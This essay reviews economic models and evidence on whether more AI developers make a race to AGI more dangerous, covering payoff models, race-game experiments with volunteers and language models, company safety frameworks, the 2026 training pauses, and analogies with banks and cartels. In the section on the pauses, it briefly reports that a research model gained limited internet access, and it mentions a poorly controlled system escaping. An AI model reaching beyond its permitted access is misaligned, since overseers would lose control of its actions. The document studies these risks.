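In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm must divide scarce resources between speed, which makes it more likely to get there first, and safety, which makes its AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. If more firms share the same total resources, more goes to speed and less to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. By the same reasoning, a merger would make the industry safer even if the merged firm had no more researchers or chips than the original firms had combined.

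They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that reaches it, but the firms race anyway.

An invented example shows how that can be rational. Suppose that a firm would gain 100 from winning and lose 200 in a catastrophe, and that whoever builds AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing one. Building AGI is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200, or −20, to the firm. If it drops out and a rival builds AGI instead, it still faces a 40 per cent chance of losing 200, which is worth −80, so it does better to race. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, this may explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while investing billions, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone.

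Tan (2025) extends this reasoning in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In the example, winning beats losing by 60. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 400 instead of 200, winning and losing would both be worse by 80, and the difference would still be 60. A shared hazard of any size therefore cancels out of the decision. Tan concludes that greater danger deters nobody and only widens the range of conditions in which developers go ahead at an expected loss.

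The size of the catastrophe cancels out exactly only if the catastrophe is just as likely whoever builds the AI. If an extra racer raises the total risk, or if its dropping out would lead others to slow down, then dropping out reduces the risk somewhat and the size of the catastrophe matters again. Both conditions seem likely to hold among three or four companies that watch each other closely.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving firms more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on how many firms are competing. With few firms, extra resources can lower the risk, because the firms put some of them into safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore raise the risk when only a few firms are competing. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors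 and then supporting the ones that remain, which is almost exactly the policy that critics of concentration fear.

Polborn (2025), one of the three, had reached a different conclusion a year earlier. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* models developers who choose how tightly to restrict what their AI may do. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they trigger a catastrophe for everyone. In this model, a single developer would choose a safe level because it has no competitors. The race is most reckless with two developers and becomes less so with each additional one.

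In Polborn's model, more developers can make the race safer, because a small loosening of the rules is less likely to decide who wins in a crowded field, while a catastrophe is just as bad for each developer however many others it kills. In one of his examples, the developers value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and small advantages count heavily. The chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then 42 per cent with two developers, 32 per cent with five and 21 per cent with ten. Another equilibrium always exists in which every developer is totally reckless, because one that tightens its rules alone gives up its chance of winning without preventing a catastrophe.

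Polborn's result depends on two assumptions that favour having more developers. The first is that an extra developer adds no new source of danger, because catastrophe depends only on whoever has the loosest restrictions. The second is that newcomers are no more reckless than the existing developers. In the model, the most eager developer sets the level of risk for everyone, and a larger group is more likely to include someone very eager. If one of the five developers valued winning at a fifth of the loss instead of a tenth, the chance of catastrophe would be 48 per cent, higher than with the original two.

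In these models, competing developers take more risk than a lone developer would, but the models differ on whether three developers are safer than ten. Cutting the field from ten to two lowers the danger if the remaining developers take over a fixed pool of resources and spend more of it on safety, but raises it if the main effect is to leave two developers racing head to head.

### The hurdle for a month's delay

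In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies the effect of an extra developer. The paper covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, each developer spends a fixed 5 per cent of its computing power on safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers.

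The catastrophe here is a loss of control over AI. Part of the danger comes from using a model of a given capability, and this danger builds up each month the model is in use. The rest comes from training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both dangers. A slower developer knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level.

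The monthly risk is called the hazard, and hazards add up. One per cent a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12, which is a probability of about 11 per cent. Gan asks how large a cut in cumulative hazard a developer would demand before it accepted one more month of delay. For equal developers racing one another, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers. The discount rate r is how much less money is worth if it comes a month later, and Gan sets it at 0.25 per cent, or 3 per cent a year. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start helps. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds of beating a given rival by e^κ, where e is about 2.718. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

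π is a share, not the number from geometry. At the end of the takeoff, one developer wins a commercial prize, but every surviving developer keeps a business worth something. π is the prize divided by the value of the prize and all those businesses together. Gan makes the prize three times as large as one business, so π is 3/(3 + N), or 0.6 for two developers, 0.5 for three and 0.43 for four.

A developer that delays by a month loses r because its income comes later, and κ(N − 1)π/N because it is less likely to win the prize. In return, its own models become safer, but they account for only one Nth of the industry's hazard. A developer that delays alone therefore gets only one Nth of the safety benefit it would get if every developer delayed. Multiplying the losses by N gives the formula.

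| Developers | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle, per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 0.5% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 1.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

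Four developers are already putting everything that safety doesn't take into capability research. A fifth therefore changes nothing, although the hurdle goes on rising.

Under a common rule, the hurdle falls to r alone, because nobody loses ground to a rival when everyone slows down together, and the industry gets the whole reduction in hazard. The rule in the table is the best one for the developers as a group. It would nearly halt capability research, holding it to 0.06 per cent of computing power for almost six years.

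Milder rules reduce the risk much less. A rule that can delay the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months would at best cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent. On the same figures, a two-month delay would cut it to about 71 per cent. Lifland expected roughly that delay from Amodei's proposed waiting period in the case of automated AI research.

The number of developers doesn't appear in the last row, so in this model, once a rule binds everyone, fifty developers are as safe as three. Having fewer developers helps only if there is no such rule, or if a small group can agree on and enforce one more easily. Gan doesn't address enforcement, which Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study in a separate model of two firms.

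### One developer's restraint

Gan's figures give an idea of how much a worried company would achieve by following David Sacks's advice and slowing down by itself. If one of three developers cuts its research to the 0.06 per cent that the common rule allows, its two rivals slow down only from 50 per cent to 35. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction achieved when the same limit binds all three. The share is similar for looser limits of 5 or 10 per cent, at 28 and 30 per cent respectively.

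An 18-point fall in the chance of catastrophe is still a lot for one company to bring about. The 27 per cent figure also understates the effect, because removing a given amount of hazard lowers the probability less when the remaining danger is high. Measured by cumulative hazard, the lone developer achieves about 41 per cent of the reduction that the common rule does. This is more than its one-third share of the industry because its rivals also slow down a little.

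A developer is unlikely to hold back alone because it would finish about four years after its rivals, and by Gan's contest formula its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about one in a hundred. A company could accept those odds if its owners cared enough about the public's safety, but investors who bought shares in the hope of the prize probably wouldn't let it.

A cautious developer also can't count on its rivals to follow. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, as UChicago Harris explains, competitors should slow down if one company can convincingly commit to moving more slowly. Gan finds that the response to a small amount of restraint depends on the number of developers, N. Rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With two developers that threshold is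 zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times what a developer keeps without it, and with four, more than eight times. This supports the racing argument in a way that the hurdle doesn't, because it suggests that rivals are more likely to match voluntary restraint when there are very few developers.

### What the numbers depend on

The row for three racing developers is an input to Gan's model rather than a result. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and chose κ so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. That choice is largely why the contest for the prize supplies 7.5 of the 8.3 points in the developers' hurdle. Discounting and the shared hazard explain only 0.75 points, so Gan had to set κ to make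 up the rest.

Gan also tries to estimate how much of the extra danger comes from the contest, but the answer depends on whether the contest is removed before or after developers are made to count all the hazard their own research adds. If the contest is removed first, three developers would put 0.33 per cent of their computing power into capability research, with a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. This closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule. If developers first have to count all the hazard, the chance of catastrophe falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest afterwards closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The average of the two shares is about 65 per cent. Because the contest and the uncounted hazard make each other worse, the 91 per cent does not measure how much commercial rivalry is to blame.

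The results are milder when Gan assumes a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The hurdle for three developers falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month, and a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest then explains 44 per cent of the gap on average. Surveys of AI researchers have produced even lower medians, of 5 to 10 per cent, though these are for AI risk in general and not for a takeoff at full speed. Below about 12 per cent, Gan's method stops working, because a month's delay removes so little hazard that three developers would spend more than half their computing power on research even with no prize to win. If the danger is that small, developers in the model still rush, but their rushing does little harm.

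An even more basic assumption is that extra time makes AI safer. When Gan removes safety learning, slowing down only prolongs exposure to dangerous models, so racing developers would not slow down at all, and a common rule would not require them to.

The effect of an extra developer also depends on whether it adds to the total hazard. In the main version of the model, total hazard at a given speed stays the same however many developers there are, so each of four developers contributes a quarter of it. Gan also tries a version in which every developer adds its own fixed amount of hazard. The hurdle is then about 7.5 per cent for two developers, 8.3 for three and 8.0 for four. Each developer moves fastest when there are three and slows down slightly when a fourth joins. Total risk still rises with each added developer, from one to five, because the fourth developer's models add more danger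 than the slight slowdown removes.

Which version is more realistic depends on what causes catastrophes. Each new company adds another chance of a catastrophic mistake, but a fourth developer adds less risk if the cause is a flaw that all models share. Adding developers doesn't make the world safer overall in either version, at least with the numbers Gan uses. That result is firmer than the claim that each developer races harder.

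Safety research is fixed at 5 per cent in this model, so its developers can only go faster and can't cut corners as Armstrong's teams do. The restriction matters because Gan's developers would otherwise move their customers' computing power into safety. They earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, whereas real companies need that income.

Gan tests a requirement that every developer devote more computing power to safety. When the requirement is 25 per cent, three racing developers put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4 per cent. Better safety methods have a similar drawback, because developers respond by racing faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain.

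Gan applies this to the accord on "super intelligence" that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September. The accord commits them to internal controls, a team that checks the controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but it sets no limit on speed, so the signatories have the same reasons to hurry as before. The audits may still make AI systems safer, but the race model can't show by how much.

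### Publishing everything

In Gan's model, the race also ends if every developer immediately publishes all its findings about capability. Developers then choose to slow to the same pace as under a common rule. They all work from one shared frontier, so a developer that does more research advances its rivals as much as itself and can't improve its odds of winning the prize. The research also raises the hazard of everybody's models, and the developer has to count all of that increase. Its hurdle falls to r. Removing the prize alone would slow developers less, because each would still count only its own part of the hazard.

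This is consistent with Armstrong and his co-authors' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, because they were considering what teams know about one another's strength. A published test score shows a rival how close it is without helping it catch up, whereas a rival can use a published method to make the same advance.

In practice, openness falls far short of this ideal. Most releases are delayed, which gives the developer a head start. Companies also keep some of their research private and can still get ahead with it. An open-weight model gives others the finished product but not necessarily the methods behind it, and the leaders, whose speed matters most, keep their best work closed. Gan also leaves out that a rule forcing only American companies to publish would hand their findings to foreign rivals.

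Two other omissions make the result look better than it should. The model counts the hazard from loss of control but not from misuse, although anyone can misuse an open-weight model. It also assumes that full publication leaves the prize intact, with each developer equally likely to win it. A company whose every advance is free to its competitors might struggle to earn enough to pay for the next one, so full publication would remove the race partly by removing the business that pays for the research. The result is still a valuable benchmark, because it shows that the danger comes from developers' separate leads and the hazard each imposes on the rest, rather than from the number of developers as such.

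### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Supporters of racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If they are right, a promise to hold back won't hold without enforcement. Critics reply that the race is closer to a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if both wait for it, but a hunter who expects the other to run off after a rabbit will do the same. In this game, each side wants to hold back as long as the other does, so an agreement will last once both believe in it.

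In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing isn't in any state's interest. They start with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to have in mind, then revise them. The table shows one side's payoffs, and only their order matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after revision | 3 | 1 |

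The revision lowers the value of a mutual race because such a race raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI. It also lowers the value of winning a one-sided race, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone if rivals can steal its models, copy them or sabotage its data centres. Racing is then no longer the better choice against every move the rival could make.

In the revised figures, racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A government with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. The argument works only if holding back is the better choice when the rival also holds back. That would be true if cooperation brought benefits of its own, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe it does.

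*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates when a side does better by not building superintelligent AI, provided its rival doesn't build it either. If neither side builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it, there is a probability p of a catastrophe in which each side loses D. Otherwise the builder gains W and the other side loses W. A side that builds while its rival holds back therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pD, which is negative when p is greater than W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. The threshold is 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

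The essay is a reply to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, who argued that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. Ash wrote that countries can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligent AI and using it are the same act, so the loser gets no chance to retaliate. In the essay's formula, the 50 per cent threshold holds only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. The fear of losing doesn't affect the threshold, because nobody loses if neither side builds.

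That fear raises the level of trust an agreement needs. With D nine times W and p at 20 per cent, a side should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will too. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, it would have to be at least 62 per cent sure. Ash's worry therefore makes mutual restraint harder to reach, but it doesn't turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

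Similar reasoning appears in a model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon built for the American research organization RAND. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from an AI that nobody controls exceeds the advantage of being first. RAND nevertheless concludes that incentives will probably keep favouring faster development. Tan objects that the model describes the choice before a race begins. Once the rival is building, only the right-hand column of the table matters, and racing is the better choice in both versions. The same holds for the essay's payoffs, where if the other side is going to build anyway, building is better by (1 − p)W, however terrible a catastrophe would be.

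Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the rival's decision is still open. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Their judgement was about states. It is harder to defend for companies after the employees' letter of July 2026, which described intense competitive pressure. But the heads of four leading developers have since said they would accept some kind of common slowdown, so their decisions still seem at least partly open.

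The companies' statements can't show which game they are playing, because a company would want a common rule in either one. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would want the rule because it can't trust itself or anyone else to hold back without one. In a stag hunt, it would want reassurance that the others will hold back too. The difference would show only if a company could break the rule unnoticed, because it would then cheat in a prisoner's dilemma but wouldn't want to in a stag hunt.

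A developer can more easily be confident that all its rivals will hold back when it has few of them. If it is 90 per cent sure that each rival will hold back, and thinks they decide independently, it can be 81 per cent sure that all of them will when it has two rivals, but only 39 per cent sure when it has nine.

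## How developers behave under competition

In the formal models, developers work out the odds and act on them. Researchers have only recently begun to test this assumption, by having volunteers and language models play a simplified race. Other evidence comes from AI companies' conduct in 2026 and from older research on banks and scientists, whose fields have much longer records.

### The race game

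The experiments use a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) set out in *To regulate or not*. Two developers must each complete W rounds of work, and the first to finish wins a large prize B. In every round, each developer chooses a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move costs a little and advances the developer at speed 1. An unsafe move is free and advances it at a higher speed, s. A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. If it plays unsafe half the time, the probability is p/2.

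When the prize is large and close, it largely determines the result. Two safe developers share the prize B after W rounds, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as fast but lose everything with probability p, so each can expect (1 − p)sB/(2W) per round. If p is above 1 − 1/s, both do better when both are safe. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one can expect (1 − p)sB/W per round, because it takes the whole prize and leaves its rival with nothing.

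Han and his co-authors assume that developers tend to copy whichever strategy has the higher payoff. Safe development then spreads only if its average payoff against safe and unsafe rivals, weighted equally, is higher than that of unsafe development. This requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, everyone would be better off safe when p is above 33 per cent, but unsafe development takes over unless p is above 78 per cent. Han and his co-authors call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone.

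The dilemma zone widens as more teams join the race. With N teams, the upper threshold is 1 − 1/(sN(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)). This gives 88 per cent for three teams and 94 per cent for five, while the lower threshold stays at 33 per cent. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team, and that team beats all the safe ones.

Below the lower threshold, the developers gain by rushing, and Han and his co-authors warn that regulation would do harm there. That advice doesn't suit a hazard shared with people outside the race, because the game counts only what the developers gain and lose. Even in a version where one developer's setback spreads, it affects only other developers. A 30 per cent chance of disaster might be a fair gamble for two companies but intolerable to everyone else.

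The result also depends on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models races in which a few developers have many rivals and most have few. Unsafe behaviour is much less common in these races, and influencing the well-connected minority can change how the rest behave. But the simulated populations have at least 100 members, so the findings are weak evidence about a field of three to five developers.

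### Volunteers in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the game with real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company in a technology race against one anonymous opponent. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which gives nine rounds on average.

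The player who was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players shared them. Unsafe moves also paid more in every round. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which cost that player everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of unsafe moves multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The table shows what each player could expect to earn, in tokens, from a nine-round race. The predictions come from an evolutionary model of the game, as Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Humans Are More Diverse*. The observed shares exclude the first round.

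| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe moves predicted | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 2% | 56% |

The model predicts that unsafe play will almost vanish at the highest risk, but the volunteers chose it as often at 90 per cent as at 60. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance and found no effect. One possible reason is that a single unsafe move is enough to beat a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that move carries a 10 per cent chance of a setback and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 tokens to about 99.

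Players took more risks when the maximum was only 10 per cent. But the researchers added that group later and recruited a different mix of people for it. South Africans made up 69 per cent of that group, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent maximum. After controlling for players' backgrounds, the difference in risk-taking is no longer statistically significant.

A rival's last move predicted a player's behaviour better than the level of risk did. In one of the main analyses, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high right after the rival made one, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. In a second analysis, which accounted for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result was narrowly short of statistical significance. Part of the link may therefore come from pairs that took risks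 from the start.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, being a step behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but the effect was not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the pattern disappeared or reversed. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons and describe them as exploratory.

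Every volunteer had exactly one rival, which is the larger gap in the evidence for the racing argument. Because nobody played alone or against several rivals, the experiment can't show that competition caused the risk-taking or that a race with more rivals is worse.

### Language models in larger races

Pham and colleagues varied the number of players, using language models instead of people. In the two-player game, the models differed far more from one another than the human groups did. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent, compared with a human average of 56 per cent.

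The researchers ran 180 larger races in which copies of one OpenAI model played against each other. The table shows how often the copies played unsafe and how much each earned per round if all played safe.

| Players | GPT-5-nano, unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe | Round payoff if all are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% | 0.33 |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% | 0 |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% | −0.2 |

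Both models were most reckless with four players, so recklessness did not rise steadily with group size. The difference between the models was much larger than any effect of group size. The players share a fixed benefit each round, so adding players also makes safety less profitable, as the last column shows. With five players, everyone loses money by being safe. The researchers therefore don't attribute the differences between group sizes to group size alone.

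It is also unclear how well such models understand the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The models' play also depended on the prompt. When it described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are useful to anyone planning to let AI agents make competitive decisions, but they are poor evidence of how a board of directors would react to a fourth competitor.

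### From small stakes to companies

A game played for a few pounds can show that people with no particular grudge or ideology tend to take risks when their rivals do, but not how strong that tendency is in a company. A chief executive has far more to gain than a volunteer, but also answers to staff who can resign, customers who can leave and courts that can award damages. Unlike the volunteers, companies can talk to each other, within the limits of antitrust law, and they face the same rivals year after year.

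The game also leaves out harm to others, the feature of AI that worries people most. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Real developers would push much of the damage onto others, so if they think only of themselves, they should be less careful than the volunteers. But some volunteers might have played more safely if an unsafe move had endangered strangers.

### When a rival moves first

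OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. All three have made some allowance for rivals that don't take the same precautions.

OpenAI's clause on competitors is the most explicit. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company may lower its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has built or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so this clause may have changed.

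Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause in October 2024. If a rival passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Version 3, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its promise to delay development applies mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead. According to the policy, if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 says more vaguely that the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

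These clauses resemble the race-game strategy of starting safe and then copying the rival. The number of developers also matters directly under these clauses, because a single defection would permit all the others to relax.

How much harm a developer does by relaxing its safeguards depends on the danger. If a rival's model already gives anyone detailed help with a weapon, withholding the same help protects few people. This reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because a second badly controlled system can escape regardless of what the first one does.

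### The pauses of 2026

Two leading developers stopped some of their work in 2026 without a common rule. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

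Anthropic's delay was longer and didn't follow an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's statement that the company put off pretraining its next model from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft and to improve how reliably the model behaves as intended. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

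A six-week delay would use up half the lead of a company three months ahead of its nearest rival. But the AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities worldwide by only two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its rivals can keep training. The estimate does not address whether the delay achieves its stated purpose of making Anthropic's next model safer.

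Anthropic's shares, which were listed on 19 November, rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, and a six-week delay is far shorter than the roughly four years that a lone developer could lose in Gan's model. Still, the rise is evidence against the idea that investors won't tolerate even a short delay by a listed company.

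The significance of the delay also depends on how fast Anthropic had been progressing. On 5 November, METR reported that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers had studied internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October. They reported that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

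According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR cautioned that the speed-up may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the change. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves about parts of the result, but they confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation and thought that help from AI was the likely cause.

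If the pace of progress has doubled, Anthropic would have to stop for half of every year to return to its earlier average speed. The finding is equally consistent with a company that believes the race is too fast but keeps accelerating and with one that likes to talk about slowing down. Only the company's behaviour under a binding rule would distinguish the two. The finding doesn't prove that Amodei's appeal in September was insincere, since most of the year in question came before it and he was asking for limits on everyone.

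Competition also limited what METR could publish. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had removed details of what was driving the speed-up. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown other developers how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check.

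Amodei argues that rivalry can also improve safety, because developers compete for researchers, many of whom care how a company behaves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, he writes, other companies almost always became more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. This kind of pressure works only if researchers have several employers to choose from, which is a reason not to let the field become too small. It probably works best for practices that slow development only slightly.

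### Banks with more or less to lose

Economists have argued for decades about whether competition makes banks reckless. Michael Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that a profitable bank is careful because it would lose its future profits if it failed. Suppose a gamble is equally likely to earn a bank 10 or make it fail, and the state repays the depositors if it fails. A bank protected from competition, with future profits worth 15, will refuse the gamble, but it will accept if competition cuts those profits to 5.

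Keeley tested this on large American bank holding companies during the 1970s and 1980s, when states were loosening the rules that had sheltered local banks. He measured market power by comparing the market value of a bank's assets with their book value. Banks with more market power held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them less likely to fail.

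In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and De Nicoló (2005) showed that the conclusion can reverse once borrowers also choose how much risk to take. Suppose a firm borrows 100 and can choose between a project that returns 120 for certain and one that returns either 132 or nothing, with equal odds. If the firm owes 105, the safe project leaves it 15 and the risky one leaves it 13.5 on average. If a bank with little competition charges more, so that the firm owes 112, the safe project leaves 8 and the risky one leaves 10 on average. The firm then chooses the risky project, which makes the bank's loans more dangerous.

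Their paper was theoretical, but Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal (2006) followed it with *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited*, which used data on about 2,500 small rural banks in the United States in 2003, and between 13,000 and 18,000 yearly observations of banks in 134 non-industrialized countries from 1993 to 2004. In both samples, banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail. *Does Competition Reduce the Risk of Bank Failure?* (Martinez-Miera and Repullo, 2010) combines the opposing effects in one model. In that model, the risk of failure usually falls as the first few competitors enter and rises again when there are many, because thin profits leave banks with less money to absorb losses.

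Keeley's mechanism applies to AI accidents that would harm the company responsible without destroying it. A developer with a valuable business has more to lose from a scandal, a lawsuit or a ban, so a few profitable developers might be more careful than many struggling ones. The mechanism applies poorly to a catastrophe that would harm a company just as much if a rival caused it, for the reason Tan gives. Boyd and De Nicoló's mechanism is specific to lending, since a customer who pays more for an AI model has no obvious reason to use it more recklessly. Banks also work under capital rules and regular inspections that have no close equivalent in AI.

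### Scientists racing to publish

Scientific races are closer to AI development, because the competitors are producing knowledge and can choose how long to work on it. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of each structure's quality, so Hill and Stein didn't have to rely on reviewers' opinions to compare them. They used what was already known about each protein to estimate how important the project had looked in advance.

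The most promising projects attracted the most competition, and scientists finished them faster but produced lower-quality protein structures. Important proteins might simply be harder to study, so Hill and Stein also looked at scientists in large publicly funded consortia, whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Among them, a project's promise was less strongly linked to speed and poor quality. This suggests that competition caused much of the rushing.

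The protein-structure study is better evidence for the racing argument than the laboratory games, because the scientists were professionals with careers at stake. However, it concerns quality rather than safety, and a later team can redo a poor protein structure but not an AI release that ends in catastrophe. The field also had many possible entrants, so the study doesn't show what would happen if the number of competitors fell from ten to three.

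In a companion paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein measured the effects of losing such a race. The losing team was 2.5 per cent less likely to publish and 18 per cent less likely to appear in a leading journal, and it received 20 per cent fewer citations. It still received about 45 per cent of the two teams' combined citations. Hill and Stein also surveyed structural biologists, who overestimated the penalty for losing. If AI executives make the same mistake, some of the race pressure comes from an exaggerated fear of second place. Google's recovery between August and November is weak evidence that falling behind does less damage than they may fear.

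## Can a few developers keep an agreement to slow down?

Fear of coming second would also make any agreement to slow down harder to keep. According to premise 4 of the racing argument, a few developers can keep such an agreement more easily than many can. Economists have long studied a similar problem in price-fixing cartels. All members gain from high prices, but each can gain more by undercutting the rest, and no court will enforce their agreement. AI developers that agree to slow down without a law to enforce the agreement are in much the same position.

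### What holds a cartel together

George Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that a cartel's main difficulty is policing its members. Each member can secretly offer discounts, and the others may have to infer the cheating from the customers they lose. Collusion therefore works best against buyers who report the prices they are offered, such as governments that open sealed bids in public.

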